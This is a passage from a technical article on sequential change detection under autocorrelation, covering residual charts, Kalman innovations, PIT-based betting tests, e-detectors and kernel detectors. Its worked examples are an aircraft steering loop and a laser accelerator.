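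Extending the coupling bound to daylight, with an error of one percentage point over 24 hours, would require a gap of about five hours between readings. That leaves five readings a day, far too few to detect a fault in time.

It is better to handle fast and slow dependence separately. The engineer can log the weather, time of day and traffic level, name the permitted conditions in the null hypothesis, and set thresholds for each one. A short gap is then enough for the motion within a condition. If the log leaves slow variation unexplained, the engineer still has to count days instead of frames, as with episodes. To check a gap chosen from one afternoon's log, the engineer can compare averages of the thinned data across many days. If they vary much more between days than within a day, the gap is too short or the null hypothesis leaves out something that changes slowly.

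## Test prediction residuals instead of raw observations

Thinning discards frames until the remaining ones are nearly independent, but an engineer who has a model of the system can keep every frame. The model predicts each observation from the past and the known control action, and the engineer runs the shift test only on the residual, which is the observation minus its prediction. Most of the difficulty is in getting the model right, but if it is right, earlier frames give no information about the next residual, so thresholds designed for independent data apply.

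### Subtract what the past and the controller explain

In the steering loop, the next position is the present one plus the steering command and a gust. If the engineer knows each position exactly and logs every command, the residual is

x(t + 1) − x(t) − u(t) = w(t),

which is the gust alone. With a gain of 0.1, positions one second apart have a correlation of 0.9, but the residuals are as independent as the gusts. If the gusts are normally distributed, limits at three of their standard deviations give an ARL of 370 seconds, with no correction for autocorrelation.

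Alwan and Roberts (1988), in *Time-Series Modeling for Statistical Process Control*, introduced this approach to factory monitoring. They fit a time-series model, chart its predictions and residuals separately, and use the residual chart to detect alarms. *EWMA control charts for autoregressive processes* (2001) covers a closed-loop version, in which the forecasts drive the controller and the forecast errors go on the chart.

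Including the control action in the prediction keeps ordinary controller changes from raising alarms. The residual above equals the gust at any gain, so the null hypothesis describes only the gusts and the aircraft's response to steering. A model that omits the action and predicts 0.9x(t) is correct only at a gain of 0.1. If someone raises the gain to 0.5, the model's residual becomes −0.4x(t) + w(t). The residual's variance rises by 21%, and three-sigma limits produce about 2.4 times as many alarms.

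A closed-loop log may not contain enough information to identify such a model. When the controller always applies u = −0.1x, any prediction of the form ax + bu with a − 0.1b = 0.9 fits the log equally well. The physically correct model has a = 1 and b = 1, but a = 0 and b = −9 leaves the same residuals. The two models' predictions differ only after the controller changes. At a gain of 0.2, the wrong model has a residual variance of 3.78 times the gust variance, and 12% of normal readings fall outside its three-sigma limits. To tell the models apart, the engineer needs logs from at least two gains, or small random steering commands added during calibration.

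### Kalman innovations and the chi-squared test

Real position readings contain perception error, so subtracting the previous reading and the command from each new reading leaves w(t) + e(t + 1) − e(t). Each error enters two consecutive residuals with opposite signs, which gives them a correlation of −1/3 if the errors are independent and have the same variance as the gusts.

A Kalman filter removes this correlation. It keeps a running estimate of the true position, predicts the next reading from that estimate and the steering command, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, called the innovation. The filter also calculates the innovation's variance. When the linear model and both noise variances are correct and the noise is normal, the innovations are independent and normally distributed. If the two noise variances are equal, the correction fraction converges to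 0.618.

For m readings at once, the chi-squared test combines the innovations r into a single number,

rᵀS⁻¹r,

where S is their predicted covariance matrix. In normal operation this number has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. For two readings, such as position and heading, the chance of exceeding a limit c is exp(−c/2), so a limit of 27.6 gives an ARL of a million frames. That figure is fragile. If the true variances are 10% larger than S, the ARL falls to about 285,000 frames.

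The filter also adapts to faults. Suppose gusts and perception errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and someone knocks the camera by 1 metre. The first innovation is 6.2 standard deviations from zero, the next 2.4 and the third 0.9, by which point the filter's position estimate follows the biased readings. If the camera mount instead slips by 1 centimetre a second, the aircraft is about 0.9 metres off the centreline after 100 seconds, yet the average innovation is only a tenth of a standard deviation from zero. Three-sigma limits would then take 353 readings on average to raise an alarm, compared with 370 when nothing is wrong. A crosswind of 1 centimetre a second produces the same readings, so no test of these innovations could distinguish the wind from the slipping mount.

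### The probability integral transform

Even when residuals are uncorrelated, a strict limit can produce far more false alarms than intended. Suppose the gusts are independent but have occasional extremes, following a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. Limits that would give one false alarm per million normally distributed gusts would give about one per 680 of these gusts, even if the limits were set using the correct variance.

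The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole predicted distribution. If Fₜ(x) is the model's probability that the next observation is at most x, given everything before it, then the PIT is Fₜ evaluated at the value that actually occurs. A correct model makes this number uniform between 0 and 1 whatever happened earlier. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, show why the PITs are also independent. For two successive values,

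P(Z₁ ≤ v and Z₂ ≤ w) = P(Z₂ ≤ w given Z₁ ≤ v) × P(Z₁ ≤ v) = w × v,

and the same step extends to any number of observations.

When an observation can take only a few values, its PIT is drawn at random from an interval assigned to the observed value. After an off frame, the sticky flag from the betting example stays off with probability 0.98, so its PIT is a random number between 0 and 0.98 if it stays off, and between 0.98 and 1 if it turns on. After an on frame, the dividing point is 0.38. The first on frame in a burst therefore gives an extreme PIT, while the on frames after it give ordinary ones. A test martingale that bets on these PITs stays within its 1% false-alarm limit, which it exceeded on the raw flag.

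A wrong model can still produce uniform PITs. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a random walk takes steps of variance 1. Before each step, a forecaster mixes the correct forecast with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. Every forecast is wrong, but the PITs are still independent and uniform. No test of the PITs would detect a shift that made the forecasts wrong in this way.

### A lasting shift nearly disappears from the residuals

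Suppose a score follows an autoregressive model with a coefficient of 0.9, and its mean rises by d and stays there. The first residual after the change contains the whole shift, because the prediction still comes from an unshifted observation. After that, the prediction rises by 0.9d, so each residual shifts by only 0.1d. Mulder and colleagues credit Apley and Shi (1999) with naming this pattern the fault signature, and note that Harris and Ross had assumed the same shift in every residual.

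Residuals also vary less than the score. Their standard deviation is 0.436σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score. A shift of one σ in the score therefore moves the first residual by 2.3 of the residuals' standard deviations and each later one by 0.23. The formula of Mulder and colleagues gives a mean wait for an alarm of 1 + β₁/p, where β₁ is the chance that the first residual stays inside the limits and p is the chance of an alarm at each later residual. The next table compares the residual chart with a chart of the raw score, whose limits at 2.71σ give the same ARL of 370. The figures for the raw score are approximate because they come from treating the score as a continuous random process.

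| Lasting shift, in σ | Mean wait, residual chart | Mean wait, raw chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 338 | about 215 |
| 1 | 223 | about 90 |
| 2 | 11 | about 17 |
| 3 | 1 | about 4 |

A residual chart either detects a shift at its opening jump or takes a long time to detect it. This fits the simulations in *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation*, which favour the Alwan–Roberts charts in most cases when the shift exceeds two standard deviations. The same comparison found that a running average of the raw data detects shifts well despite correlation. Zhang (1999), in *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data*, also warns that a residual chart can be worse at detecting shifts than a raw chart or a running average.

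Negative autocorrelation reverses the result. With a coefficient of −0.5, as in a loop that overcorrects, a lasting shift of size d appears in the residuals as d at first and as 1.5d afterward. The residual chart then detects a one-σ shift after about 10 observations, compared with 44 for independent data. Wieringa (1998) therefore prefers the residual chart for negative autocorrelation and the raw chart with modified limits for positive autocorrelation.

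Many disturbances in a control loop build up gradually instead of starting with a jump. A crosswind, for example, pushes the aircraft a little each second, and the position takes many seconds to settle at its new average. If the eventual offset is one σ, every residual shifts by 0.1σ from the start, and the residual chart takes about 293 seconds to raise an alarm, compared with roughly 100 seconds for the raw chart. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* makes the general point that a chart of the observations can work well when the same inertia acts on both the disturbance and the normal noise.

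A CUSUM of the residuals recovers the loss by adding up the small shifts. When designed for a lasting shift of 0.23 residual standard deviations and given a threshold of 13.8, it takes about 524 observations to detect a one-σ shift, the same as the raw CUSUM with its threshold raised to 262. A detector that also tested for the initial jump could save up to 100 observations. Using residuals therefore doesn't slow detection here, provided the test accumulates evidence and the model is correct.

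### Model errors and the false-alarm rate

Engineers estimate the coefficient from a log, and the estimation error stays in the residuals. If the true coefficient is 0.9 and the fitted one is r̂, each residual contains an extra (0.9 − r̂) times the previous score. This extra term is autocorrelated because the scores are.

For limits on single residuals, a small error in the fitted coefficient hardly matters. With a log of 1,000 observations, the coefficient's standard error is 0.014, and an error of that size raises the variance of the residuals by 0.1%. A CUSUM is much more sensitive because it adds up slow excursions. The residuals contain a fraction 1 − r̂ of each slow excursion, so a fitted coefficient of 0.886 leaves 0.114 of it instead of 0.1, which makes the variance of a long sum 30% too large. The next table shows the effect on the residual CUSUM's ARL, as a multiple of its value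 with the correct coefficient, under the same Brownian approximation as for the raw CUSUM.

| Observations in the log | Coefficient one standard error too low | Coefficient one standard error too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Depending on the sample, the shortest log can produce twenty times as many false alarms as intended or a detector that is slower than necessary. Error in the estimated mean can be as harmful. After 1,000 observations, the mean's standard error is 0.14σ, and an error of that size in the wrong direction cuts the ARL of a one-sided CUSUM to about 4% of the target.

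Lee (2004), in *Robust Design of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Processes with Model Uncertainty*, likewise says that residual charts are sensitive to modelling errors and often give too many false alarms. One remedy is to widen the limits according to the uncertainty in the fitted model. Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteed conditional ARL performance in the presence of autocorrelation*, study limits that make the installed chart's average run length (ARL) reach its target with a chosen probability. This is a stronger guarantee than reaching the target on average over all the logs the engineer might have collected.

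Gandy and Kvaloy, in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, find the adjustment by resampling the calibration data. For an autoregressive score, an engineer could do this as follows:

1. Fit the model to the log and simulate many artificial logs of the same length from it.
2. Refit the model to each artificial log.
3. For each refit, find the threshold that gives the target ARL on data from the original fit.
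4. Install a threshold that is high enough for 90% of the refits.

This would raise the CUSUM threshold from 13.8 to about 15.3 with 10,000 observations, or about 18.7 with 1,000, allowing only for error in the coefficient. The detection delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold.

Resampling cannot allow for a cause that the model leaves out. In the earlier example, the score is logged once a second, and 90% of its variance comes from steering and 10% from daylight. An autoregressive model fitted to neighbouring observations has a coefficient of 0.91, and the correlation between its neighbouring residuals is −0.005, which is small enough to pass almost any check. Yet the residuals have an autocorrelation time of about 35 seconds, because each one contains a small share of the same daylight. A nominal 5% test on the average of an hour of residuals would raise a false alarm 59% of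 the time. The engineer should therefore check the variance of long residual averages on separate days, as well as the correlation between neighbours.

### Bet against the forecasts

Arnold and colleagues turn the PITs into a sequential test using e-values, nonnegative numbers whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. Before each observation, a gambler picks a beta distribution by fitting it to the earlier PITs, then multiplies the capital by that distribution's density at the new PIT:

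E(z) = zᵃ⁻¹(1 − z)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) makes the average over the interval equal to one. A beta density can slope towards one end, which matches biased forecasts, or pile up at both ends, which matches forecasts that are too narrow. The first ten observations place no bet, so that the fit can stabilise. If the one-step forecasts are calibrated, a threshold of 100 again gives a PFA of at most 1%.

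The implementation by Arnold and colleagues ignores PITs of exactly 0 or 1 because they would make the bet zero or infinite. A shift monitor should change this default. When an observation falls far outside a forecast, the computer rounds the PIT to 0 or 1, so the monitor would ignore the strongest evidence of a shift. It can instead replace such values with the nearest number it can represent strictly between 0 and 1.

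The null hypothesis is that the forecasts are calibrated, which is stricter than "conditions have not changed". Suppose a model has always understated the standard deviation by 5%. A gambler who knew this would reach a capital of 100 after about 1,900 frames, or a minute and a half of video, and one who had to learn it would need a few minutes more. Used as a shift alarm, the test would have a PFA of 100%, even though nothing had changed. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, test a weaker hypothesis for yes-or-no events, that one forecaster predicts at least as well as another. An engineer could use their test to check whether the model still beats a simple baseline.

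Forecasts several steps ahead need another correction, because their errors overlap. At 20 frames a second, two forecasts that each look one second ahead, made one frame apart, share 19 of their 20 frames of gusts. Arnold and colleagues split a stream of h-step forecasts into h interleaved subsequences, each using every h-th forecast, and run a separate bet on each. They average the highest capital that each bet has reached so far, and reject when the average is at least

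e × log(h) / α, where e is about 2.718.

The reciprocal of the highest capital each bet has reached is a valid p-value, so this is again the harmonic-mean correction for arbitrary dependence. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) applies the same factor to forecasts of several quantities at once. For one-second forecasts at a 1% level, the threshold rises from 100 to 814. Each bet also uses only one frame in 20. If every forecast added 0.05 to the logarithm of the capital, a one-step test would raise an alarm after 92 frames and the one-second test after about 2,700.

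Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied these tests to monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, up to 12 months ahead. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict many economic series together, produced overconfident forecasts, mainly during the US financial crisis and the euro area's inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests on the whole sample often missed such failures because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Simple autoregressive models were generally well calibrated. Short records limit the method at long horizons: the euro area had 175 evaluation months, so each of the 12 subsequences for 12-month forecasts had only about 14 observations.

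### A drift monitor for a laser accelerator

*Physics-Informed Drift Diagnosis for Laser-Plasma Accelerator Operations* (Labun, Hojbota and colleagues, 2026) tests the innovations directly for correlation. The accelerator fires laser pulses into a plasma to produce an electron beam, whose energy drifts over a working shift. A Kalman filter tracks three hidden quantities, including the laser's strength at its focus. Commanded settings such as gas pressure enter the model as known inputs, so an operator's adjustment changes the prediction without adding uncertainty.

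The monitor computes the correlation between neighbouring energy innovations within separate windows of 40 shots. For independent innovations this estimate averages −1/39, so the limits are −1/39 ± 1.96/√40, or −0.336 and 0.284. Three successive windows above the upper limit indicate drift, and three below the lower limit indicate that the filter is overcorrecting and needs refitting. A second check compares the average chi-squared statistic in each window with its expected range.

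In 20,000 simulated sessions of 400 shots with a correct model, a rule based on the correlation check that raises an alarm at the first crossing gave a false alarm in 85.0% of sessions. Using separate windows and requiring three crossings in a row reduced this to 0.01%. Labun and colleagues attribute the high rate of such first-crossing rules to overlapping windows, but ten independent windows with a 5% false-alarm rate each would still give a false alarm in 40% of sessions. Most of the improvement therefore comes from requiring three crossings in a row. The 0.01% rate is based on about two sessions in 20,000, so it is uncertain by a factor of several.

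However, the checks detect drift slowly and sometimes miss it. An alarm takes at least 120 shots, and neither check raised one in two drifting sessions in which the beam lost 10 to 12 million of its roughly 680 million electronvolts. The filter had followed the drift, just as the aircraft's filter follows a slipping camera. In one of these sessions, the correlations were negative in all nine windows and averaged −0.21, about 3.5 standard errors below the expected value. A test that pooled the windows would therefore have detected that the filter was overcorrecting. Labun and colleagues used only synthetic data from the same family of models as the filter and did not cover feedback control, so the 0.01% figure does not account for model error on a real machine.

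### Learned predictors of camera images

For a camera, the predictor would be a neural network that forecasts the next image from earlier images and the steering command. No published proof appears to establish a false-alarm rate for a shift test that treats the residuals of such a network as independent. The PIT also needs a measure of the network's uncertainty for every frame. Labun and colleagues point out that a neural network does not provide this measure without additional methods, and that it needs a large, well-sampled dataset.

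Image prediction errors are also likely to persist from frame to frame. If the network predicts a runway intersection badly, the residuals may stay large for the whole crossing, and better predictions of ordinary motion would not make those frames independent. Two of the robot monitors described earlier build on world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop, and both set their thresholds from whole rollouts.

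The same approach needs less data if the model predicts only the score that the shift test uses, such as the estimated cross-track error, from its recent values and the steering command. If each run's score is its largest residual, the per-episode bound for exchangeable runs holds no matter how wrong the model is, and a better model only makes the alarm more sensitive.

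## Use a detector whose guarantee allows dependence

A residual test treats prediction errors as independent, which is safe only if the model gives the correct distribution of every observation. Some detectors have false-alarm guarantees that require only a weaker assumption about the next observation given the past. These guarantees hold under any dependence consistent with that assumption.

### Make every bet fair given the past

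A betting test is conditionally valid if each factor has an expected value of at most one given everything seen so far. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however the observations depend on one another. In a closed loop, the information seen so far can include the steering commands, so the gambler may use them to choose the next bet.

The failed bet on the sticky flag broke this rule by assuming a 5% chance of an on frame whatever came before. After an off frame, the true chance of an on frame is 0.02. A bettor who fears that bursts will start twice as often can bet on 0.04 against 0.02. The factors are 0.04/0.02 = 2 if the flag turns on and 0.96/0.98 = 0.980 if it stays off, so the expected factor is

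0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.980 = 1.

After an on frame, the bettor can either leave the capital alone or bet on longer bursts with 0.8 against 0.62. Every bet is now fair, so a threshold of 100 gives a PFA of at most 1%. If bursts start twice as often, the capital grows by about 0.7% a frame and reaches 100 in roughly 640 frames, or 32 seconds at 20 frames a second.

The guarantee also holds if the chance is below 0.02, because the expected factor is then less than one. If the bettor bets only after off frames, the null hypothesis can therefore be "after an off frame, the chance of an on frame never exceeds 2%, whatever has happened before". Weather, position and the controller may all influence the flag within that limit, so the flag doesn't have to be a Markov chain.

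But the limit has to cover the worst moment, not just the average. If the chance were 2.5% throughout normal operation, the probability of ever reaching 100 would be between 12% and 15%. An engineer who sets the limit at 4% to cover fog can no longer detect a doubling from 2% to 4% in clear weather.

### Bet on the conditional mean of a bounded score

The same idea works for a score between 0 and 1 whose distribution nobody knows. Saha and Ramdas use the factor

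1 + λ(X − θ),

where X is the next score, θ is its mean given the past, and λ is the size of the bet. Keeping λ between −1/(1 − θ) and 1/θ stops the factor from going negative. With θ = 0.3 and λ = 1, a score of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.6 and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8. The expected factor is one whenever the conditional mean is θ, even if the scores scatter more in some minutes than in others and no two of them have the same distribution.

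You don't have to choose λ in advance, because an average of fair bets is also fair. Saha and Ramdas average over a range of bets, and the result adapts to the data. They tested a null mean of 0.3 on independent scores with a true mean of 0.5. The capital reached 100,000 after a median of 153 observations when every score was 0 or 1, but after a median of 28 when the scores clustered around 0.5.

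A constant conditional mean is a strong assumption for closed-loop data, though. It means that earlier scores don't help predict the average of the next one, so the scores can't be autocorrelated. In the steering loop with a gain of 0.1, an aircraft one metre right of the centreline will on average be 0.9 metres right of it a second later, so its position violates the condition at almost every step.

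A one-sided version keeps λ at zero or above and requires only that the conditional mean never exceed θ. It remains valid on correlated data, but θ must be at least as high as the highest conditional mean in normal operation, which is 0.62 for the sticky flag. With θ at 0.62, the monitor's wealth would shrink even if the flag's long-run rate rose from 5% to 20%.

Residuals suit this bet better than raw scores because a good predictor removes the part of the mean that depends on the past. If each residual is equally likely to be positive or negative given the past, the engineer can bet on its sign alone. Multiplying the capital by 1.2 after a positive residual and by 0.8 after a negative one is then fair whatever the sizes of the residuals, even with the occasional extreme gust that ruined the strict three-sigma limits. However, this bet cannot detect a fault that changes only the spread of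 the residuals.

### Restart the bets to get an e-detector

The repaired flag bet is slow to detect a change that follows a long period of normal operation. During that period, the capital shrinks by about 0.6% a frame, so after an hour it is around e⁻⁴³⁴. If bursts then became twice as frequent, the gambler would need another 50 minutes to recover the losses and reach 100.

The remedy is to let a new gambler start with one dollar at every frame and to add up all their holdings, as Shiryaev–Roberts does. The total is an e-detector, which is a nonnegative process M that starts at zero and satisfies

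E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ when nothing has changed. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data seen so far. To see why the total qualifies, take the gambler who starts at frame s. That gambler puts in a dollar only if the process has not stopped before frame s, so their expected holding at τ is at most P(τ ≥ s). Adding these probabilities over all s gives exactly E[τ]. Each gambler's bets must be fair given the data from before that gambler started, which is conditional validity again.

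The ARL bound then follows as it did for Shiryaev–Roberts. If T is the first time that M reaches A,

A ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T].

If there is some chance that M never reaches A, the ARL is infinite and the bound holds anyway. Stopping at frame m or at the alarm, whichever comes first, gives

A × P(T ≤ m) ≤ E[the smaller of T and m] ≤ m,

which is the m/A limit on early false alarms from the first section. Neither proof mentions independence, and Shin and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee holds whether or not the data are i.i.d. For the sticky flag with known transition probabilities, a threshold of a million guarantees an ARL of a million frames. Detecting a doubling in burst starts then takes roughly 1,900 frames, or a minute and a half.

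Lorden (1971) proposed an earlier, related method that starts a new sequential test at every observation and raises an alarm when any one of them rejects. Shin and colleagues show that this method is an e-detector whose value jumps to the threshold in one step. An e-detector that instead adds up partial evidence from many tests can cross the threshold sooner.

### What e-detectors guarantee beyond the ARL

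Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, strengthened the m/A limit. For an e-detector with threshold A, and any stopping time σ,

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ] / A.

The horizon σ can depend on the data. This matters for a vehicle because a pilot may end a session early when the picture looks bad, or a controller may end a run when the aircraft reaches the hangar. If sessions last 72,000 frames on average and the threshold is a million, the chance of a false alarm during a session is at most 7.2%. This bound holds for any stopping rule that uses only the data so far.

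Ramdas also proved the converse, again without assuming independence. Any alarm rule that satisfies this inequality for every σ can be written as an e-detector crossing a threshold. The proof uses the process that equals zero until the alarm and A from then on, which meets the definition of an e-detector. An engineer who wants this guarantee can therefore consider only e-detectors without excluding any rule that provides it. The theorem does not help build a sensitive detector, because the process in the proof only records whether the alarm has occurred.

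An ARL alone barely restricts early false alarms. Ramdas gives the example of a control chart with an ARL of 100 whose limit is easier to cross at the first observation than afterwards. It detects a one-standard-deviation shift at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the best e-detector, but it also gives a false alarm there 10% of the time. On a monitor that restarts with every taxi run, that would mean a false alarm in at least a tenth of runs. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also requires more than an ARL guarantee when the data are independent.

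E-detectors are also easy to combine, because the average of two e-detectors is itself an e-detector. An engineer who watches both the camera and the steering command can therefore average the two totals and keep the threshold at A. If only one signal reacts, its total has to reach 2A, but this adds little delay because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. However, each gambler's bets must be fair given the past of both signals. A bet that is fair given only the camera's past may be unfair given the steering's past as well. Ramdas shows that processes that guarantee only the ARL can lose that guarantee when averaged.

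### A Markov chain with unknown transitions

The bets on the flag so far used known limits on the transition probabilities. In the appendix to their 2026 paper, Saha and Ramdas remove that requirement for a two-state Markov chain. The chance of an on frame is p after an off frame and q after an on frame. Both are unknown, but they stay constant in normal operation and lie between some small κ and 1 − κ.

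The detector works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate pair (p, q) and a starting frame s.
2. Before each new frame, estimate the chance of an on frame from the transitions since s. If n earlier frames were in the present state and k of them led to an on frame, the estimate is (k + ½)/(n + 1).
3. Multiply the capital by the estimated probability of what happens next, divided by the candidate's probability of it.
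4. Add up the capital over all starting frames.
5. Repeat for every candidate pair and keep the smallest total. Raise an alarm when it reaches A.

Suppose the present frame is off, and one of the 49 earlier off frames since s was followed by an on frame. The estimated probability that the flag turns on next is then 1.5/50 = 0.03. Against a candidate p of 0.02, the next factor is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 if the flag turns on and 0.97/0.98 = 0.990 if it doesn't. The expected factor under the candidate is one, because multiplying each factor by its candidate probability leaves the estimated probabilities, 0.03 and 0.97, which add up to one.

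The guarantee holds even when p and q are unknown, because the detector takes the smallest total over the candidate pairs. The true pair is one of the candidates, and its total is an e-detector. The smallest total is never larger, so it is an e-detector too. For every pair in the permitted range, the ARL is therefore at least A, and the chance of an alarm by frame m is at most m/A. In effect, the detector raises an alarm only when no constant pair fits the whole stream.

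For a PFA guarantee, each gambler starts with a smaller stake than the one before, and the stakes add up to at most one dollar. A standard choice is to make the stake at frame s proportional to 1/(s × (1 + log s)²). With a threshold of 1/α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

Saha and Ramdas replace each gambler's capital with the average of that capital and 1, which simplifies the proof about delay. Every gambler then contributes at least half a dollar, so the total reaches A by frame 2A whatever the data. With A set to one million, the ARL detector therefore always raises an alarm within 28 hours. Omitting the modification removes this forced alarm and preserves the false-alarm guarantee.

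#### How long detection takes

For large thresholds and changes that come late enough, the delay of the ARL detector is about log(A)/I, where I measures how far the new transitions differ from the old ones:

I = (share of off frames) × kl(p₁, p₀) + (share of on frames) × kl(q₁, q₀).

The shares are those after the change, and kl(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)). If p doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 and q stays the same, I is 0.0072 and the delay is about 1,900 frames for an ARL of a million. To a first approximation, this delay is the same as with known transitions.

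At thresholds used in practice, delays are longer than the formula gives. Saha and Ramdas did not simulate the Markov detector, but in a simplified version for independent yes-or-no data with a threshold of 100,000, the median delay was 314 observations, compared with the formula's 132. The shrinking stakes in the PFA version also lengthen its delay. With α = 1% and a change after an hour, the formula gives a delay of about 3,000 frames.

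An early change can be impossible to detect reliably, because the null hypothesis also permits the new transition probabilities. If frames are independent and the probability that a frame is on rises from 5% to 20% after ten frames, a detector whose false-alarm probability is at most 1% for every constant rate has at most a 35% chance of ever detecting the change.

The engineer can run the detector through a calibration log first, so that any change during service comes late in the data. The null hypothesis is then that the log and the new run share the same p and q. If the engineer instead restarts the detector every morning, each day can have its own p and q, so ordinary weather differences between days cause no false alarms. However, the detector then treats a fault present from the day's first frame as normal.

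#### When the flag is not a two-state chain

The guarantee covers a stream only if the present frame contains everything relevant about the past, and camera data rarely meet that condition. Suppose bursts start after 1% of off frames on open runway and 5% near an intersection. The detector would treat the approach to an intersection as a change in p. By the same formula, it would reach a threshold of a million in about 380 frames. The intersection stretch in an earlier TaxiNet example lasted 600 frames, so a normal crossing could cause an alarm.

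Adding "near an intersection" as a state would fix this problem, but it would also double the number of unknown transition probabilities to estimate from data. The computation grows too, because the exact method keeps transition counts for every starting frame, which is 72,000 sets after an hour. Dropping some gamblers reduces the work and is safe because it can only lower the total. Saha and Ramdas credit Gulaguli and colleagues (2025) with a related detector for chains that depend on several past observations. It uses data compression to learn the new behaviour.

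### Detectors that rely on forgetting

For a camera score with continuous values, nobody can list all the transitions. Several detectors instead assume that the stream's dependence on its past fades at some minimum rate. The usual assumption is Doeblin's condition, which requires a number of steps ℓ, a probability λ and a fixed distribution φ such that, from any state, the state ℓ steps later is a fresh draw from φ with probability at least λ.

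The sticky flag satisfies this with ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.4, because its two possible next-frame distributions overlap by 0.02 + 0.38. If the gusts in the steering loop with a gain of 0.1 are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, the position stays within 5 metres of the centreline, and ℓ = 30 seconds gives a λ of about 0.75. If the gusts are normally distributed, no ℓ and λ satisfy the condition, because the aircraft could start arbitrarily far from the centreline.

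Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, built a CUSUM on this assumption. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance behind the kernel two-sample tests described earlier, to compare a sliding window with a reference log. The comparison uses pairs of neighbouring observations instead of single ones. This matters for the left-right stream, where a change in the repeat probability from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the share of left and right at one half but changes the pairs. At each step, the detector adds the MMD minus an allowance for estimation error and a small margin ε. With threshold b, the expected time to a false alarm is at least about

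(2/3) × exp(4ε(b − a)/a²), where a = 2(ℓ + 1)/λ.

Here ℓ and λ describe the whole window, whose dependence on the past lasts longer than a single frame's. For the sticky flag and windows of 21 frames, ℓ is 21, λ is 0.4 and a is 110. An MMD with the usual Gaussian kernel can't exceed √2, so even with the best ε, the detector needs at least 86,000 frames (72 minutes) to cross a threshold with a guaranteed ARL of a million, however large the change. The proof also averages over reference logs, while the monitor keeps using the same one, so the guarantee doesn't cover the risk of an unlucky log.

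Chen, Tang and Gupta simulated a four-dimensional control system. They subtracted a number large enough to keep every step negative in normal operation, rather than computing these constants. The detector reacted soon after the mean or variance of the noise changed, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate.

#### Separate blocks and hidden states

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, use separate blocks of m observations and compare each one with a new reference block. They add MMD − σ to a CUSUM and prove that the ARL is at least m × exp(qc), where c is the threshold and q depends on how fast the chain forgets. If the effect of the starting state is at most R × λᵗ after t steps (this λ is a decay rate, so smaller is better), the theorem requires

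σ > 2√((2 − 2λ + 4R)/((m − 1)(1 − λ))).

σ must also be smaller than the MMD that the change causes, or the CUSUM won't rise. For the sticky flag, R is 0.95 and λ is 0.6. With a kernel that scores 1 for identical pairs and 0 for all others, a doubling in burst starts causes an MMD of 0.073. Meeting both requirements takes blocks of more than 8,700 frames, or over seven minutes.

Zhang and colleagues used blocks of 5 to 15 observations in their experiments. With blocks of five, the theorem requires σ to exceed 1.41 even for independent data, but they set it between 0.45 and 0.55. None of their settings meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem does not guarantee the ARLs they measured. Their proof also mistakenly bounds a probability by a number below one in a range where the probability can equal one. Correcting this makes the requirement on m even stricter.

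The measured results are good. In a simulated electrical microgrid sampled every millisecond, the detector at one setting took 7.3 samples on average to detect a jump in the mean of a disturbance, with an ARL of about 161,000 samples. Detecting a change in variance took 112 samples at a similar ARL. In a simulated solar plant, Zhang and colleagues compared their kernel detector with a CUSUM of residuals from a Kalman filter whose model had one wrong capacitance. At a mean delay of about 20 samples, the kernel detector had an ARL of 4,486 and the residual CUSUM had one of 225, so a detector that needs no model can evidently do better when the model is wrong.

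The method also extends to hidden Markov models, where the observation depends on a hidden state. This is closer to a camera on an aircraft, whose images depend on position, heading, controller memory and weather. But the hidden state's dependence on its past also has to fade quickly. With R about 1 and σ = 0.45, a state that includes weather with a time constant of an hour needs blocks of 5.7 million frames, or more than three days, to meet the same condition.

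#### Learned transition models

Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, train neural networks to learn the gradient of the log density of the next observation given the present one, which avoids calculating the density itself. One network learns normal transitions and another learns the transitions after a particular change, so the engineer needs data from before and after that change. The CUSUM adds up a difference between the two models' fits that is negative on average before the change and positive afterwards. It clips each step at a fixed limit because the proof requires bounded steps.

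Their bound on the expected time to a false alarm is

(2√2/3) × exp(4δ(b − μ)/μ²), where μ = 2(ℓ + 1)B/λ,

B is the largest possible step and −δ is the average step in normal operation. The paper describes ℓ and λ as "generally unknown and difficult to estimate in practice", and sets μ to 2.05B because that value matched its simulations. The definition doesn't allow this value, because ℓ is at least 1 and λ is at most 1, which makes μ at least 4B.

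In their simulated ten-dimensional process, B is 600 and δ is about 513. With μ = 2.05B, a threshold of about 11,500 appears to guarantee an ARL of a million steps. With μ = 4B, the same threshold guarantees an ARL of only 24 steps. The detector may still be fine. In one simulated run, a version without clipping detected the change after 16 steps, and Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh measured false alarms on a run of a million normal steps. An engineer could cite that measurement as evidence instead of the formula.

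#### Can the engineer know the constants?

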